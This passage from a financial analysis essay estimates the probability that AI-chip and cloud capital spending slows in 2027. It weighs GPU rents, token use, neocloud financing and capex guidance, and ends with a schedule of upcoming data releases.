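If all three signals reflect the same news, the second and third add no information, and the correct estimate is 25%, not the 75% an analyst would reach by treating them as independent.

CoreWeave's shares dropped 11% on the day SemiAnalysis published its note on SpaceX, and within a week the story had appeared in 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry* and Parekh's newsletter. The articles all relied on the note, and investors had probably read it too, so these were not four independent warnings. SemiAnalysis had also cut its own chip forecasts 11 days earlier, so that signal came from the same firm. Ornn's prices are better additional evidence because they come from other companies' deals.

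Good news can also be counted more than once. Record figures from TSMC, the server makers, Nvidia and the cloud companies mostly reflect the same chips at four stages of the supply chain, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single record.

### The evidence in early December 2026

Data on token use help interpret the fall in rents. Paid use of large AI models rose 79% from October to November while average prices fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending therefore rose only 8%, compared with 40% in October.

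Ramp manages spending for tens of thousands of US companies. Their token spending rose 42% in July, but only 1.5% over August and September combined and 1.65% in October. Growth slowed first among the largest customers. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, argued that cheaper tokens no longer attracted enough extra use to raise total spending, because many office tasks don't need a smarter model. But in Ramp's newest figures, for the week to November 15, spending was 12% higher than a month earlier, with use up 27% and prices down 11%.

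The two sources differ sharply on October, presumably because they cover different customers. Both show use growing quickly in November, which makes a general loss of interest in AI unlikely.

The table groups the main series by cause. The expected leads are over reported capex and come mostly from the earlier estimates.

| Series | Latest value | Direction | Expected lead | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
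| **Demand** | | | | |
| OpenAI's run rate | About $50bn in November | Flat | 6 months or more, very uncertain | Warning, though mainly lost market share |
| Anthropic's run rate | $81bn on October 31 | Up | Same | Still growing, more slowly than in spring |
| Paid token use | Up 79% in November | Up | Unknown | Use is outpacing price cuts |
| GPU rents | B200 $9.52, B300 $10.85 | Below autumn peaks | Unknown; about 3 months over contract prices | Shortage is easing |
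| **Financing** | | | | |
| Neocloud spending forecast, 2027–30 | $755bn | Cut by 40% | Unknown | Weaker borrowers may order less |
| CoreWeave's bonds | Some yield about 18% | Price down | Unknown | Same |
| **Plans and reservations** | | | | |
| Four cloud companies' 2026 guidance | $720–740bn | Up since January | About 6 months | More spending in 2027, pace unknown |
| AWS's contract backlog | $578bn | Up 17% in a quarter | 6 months or more | Strong, but relies heavily on Anthropic |
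| TSMC's packaging target for the end of 2027 | About 200,000 wafers a month | Up | 6–9 months | Suppliers expect growth |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | $390bn | Up, but new ones fell by a quarter | Up to 5 months | Strong, and costly if demand falls |
| **Output and spending** | | | | |
| TSMC's October sales | NT$586.9bn | Up 60% in a year | 2–4 months, or none in a shortage | Shows supply better than demand |
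| Hon Hai's October sales | NT$1.3tn | Record | 1–2 months | No buildup before assembly |
| Four cloud companies' capex | $210bn in the third quarter | Up 84% in a year | None | Reflects earlier orders |
| **Construction** | | | | |
| Large sites due in 2027 | Over 24 gigawatts | Up | Little or none for chips | Buildings are a smaller obstacle |

TSMC's record October sales are compatible with OpenAI's flat run rate because the two reflect different times and different customers. The chips TSMC sold in October fill orders placed months before OpenAI stalled, and most of them will never run OpenAI's models. Falling rents are also consistent with rapidly growing token use. By the scarcity test, that combination suggests supply is catching up.

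### From the table to a probability

Cloud spending slowed sharply in 2019, and Meta cut its own spending in 2023. One or two slowdowns in about eight years suggest a starting probability of roughly 12% to 25% a year, and this calculation uses 20%. It leaves out the banks' forecasts because they rely on much of the same evidence as the table. The weights are judgements, since nobody has measured how often these signals come before a slowdown.

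| Evidence | Effect on the odds | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 20% |
| Demand | × 1.5 | 27% |
| Financing | × 1.5 | 36% |
| Plans and reservations | ÷ 3 | 16% |
| Output, spending and construction | None | 16% |

The probability that the four companies spend less than $263 billion in July to September 2027 is therefore about 16%. If the demand and financing signals reflect the same bad news, the probability drops to 11%. If company plans deserve little weight, as Cisco's confidence in December 2000 might suggest, and so should divide the odds by only 1.5, the probability rises to 27%. The probability of a slowdown in 2028 is higher than any of these estimates, because a slowdown has more time to develop and the companies have promised less for that year.

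### How an optimist and a sceptic would read it

An optimist would say that November's rents came down from an extreme. Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, expects demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026. SemiAnalysis still assumes rents of about $12 an hour for systems with Nvidia's GB300, and thinks new Blackwell projects remain profitable at SpaceX's lower prices. The optimist would add that OpenAI has lost customers to competitors who also need chips, and that cheaper computing will bring in more users. This case relies a good deal on sellers' statements and on output figures that would look excellent for months after orders fell.

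The sceptic would start with neoclouds, the companies that can least afford a fall in chip rents. They often borrow against their chips, so lower rents reduce how much they can borrow just as lenders grow cautious. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's finance arm has said it won't lend to specialist AI cloud start-ups. Anthropic's shares closed below their listing price on November 24, which could make its next fundraising harder. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, a 43% increase. If demand grew by only 25%, the shortage could turn into a surplus within the year, and Nvidia would have $390 billion of supplies on order. One of Goldman Sachs's trading heads considers oversupply a bigger medium-term risk than power or permits.

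The optimist and the sceptic disagree mainly about whether hyperscalers would buy the chips that neoclouds could no longer afford. The optimist has the better case for 2027, because hyperscalers do most of the spending and have said they will spend more. The sceptic's case is stronger for 2028, because by then the new supply will have arrived and companies will have had time to change their plans.

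### Releases through May 2027

The dates below follow the companies' usual schedules, and the thresholds are judgements to fix before the figures arrive.

| Expected date | Release | Would support the optimist | Would support the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 10 and January 10 | TSMC's November and December sales | Average above NT$554bn | Average below NT$538bn |
| December and March | Oracle's results | Keeps its spending plan and can borrow | Cuts the plan for lack of money or customers |
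| Mid-January | TSMC's 2027 capex plan | $75bn or more | $64bn or less |
| Late January to early February | Four cloud companies' 2027 guidance | About $1.1tn | About $910bn |
| Second half of February | Nvidia's results | New supply commitments above $140bn | Below $100bn, with finished stock growing faster than sales |
| February or March | Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue | Above $21bn | Below $20bn, which would imply little growth after October |
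| Late April to May | First-quarter results from the cloud companies and Nvidia | Higher guidance | Lower guidance without an accounting change |

The cloud companies' guidance deserves the most weight, and TSMC's monthly sales deserve the least because its factories are full. Guidance rose by about 14% between January and October 2026. Starting guidance of $910 billion in 2027 would put the probability of the slowdown at about 50%, because the same percentage rise would take it to about $1.04 trillion, or $259 billion a quarter. Starting guidance of $1.1 trillion would average $275 billion a quarter even without a rise, and would reduce the probability to below 5%.

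Rents could change the estimate before then. If the B200's rent fell below about $6 an hour, its level before the autumn surge, and token use also stopped growing, demand would probably be weakening. Doubling the odds in response would raise the probability from 16% to 27%. If rents fell while token use kept climbing, a much smaller change would be justified.
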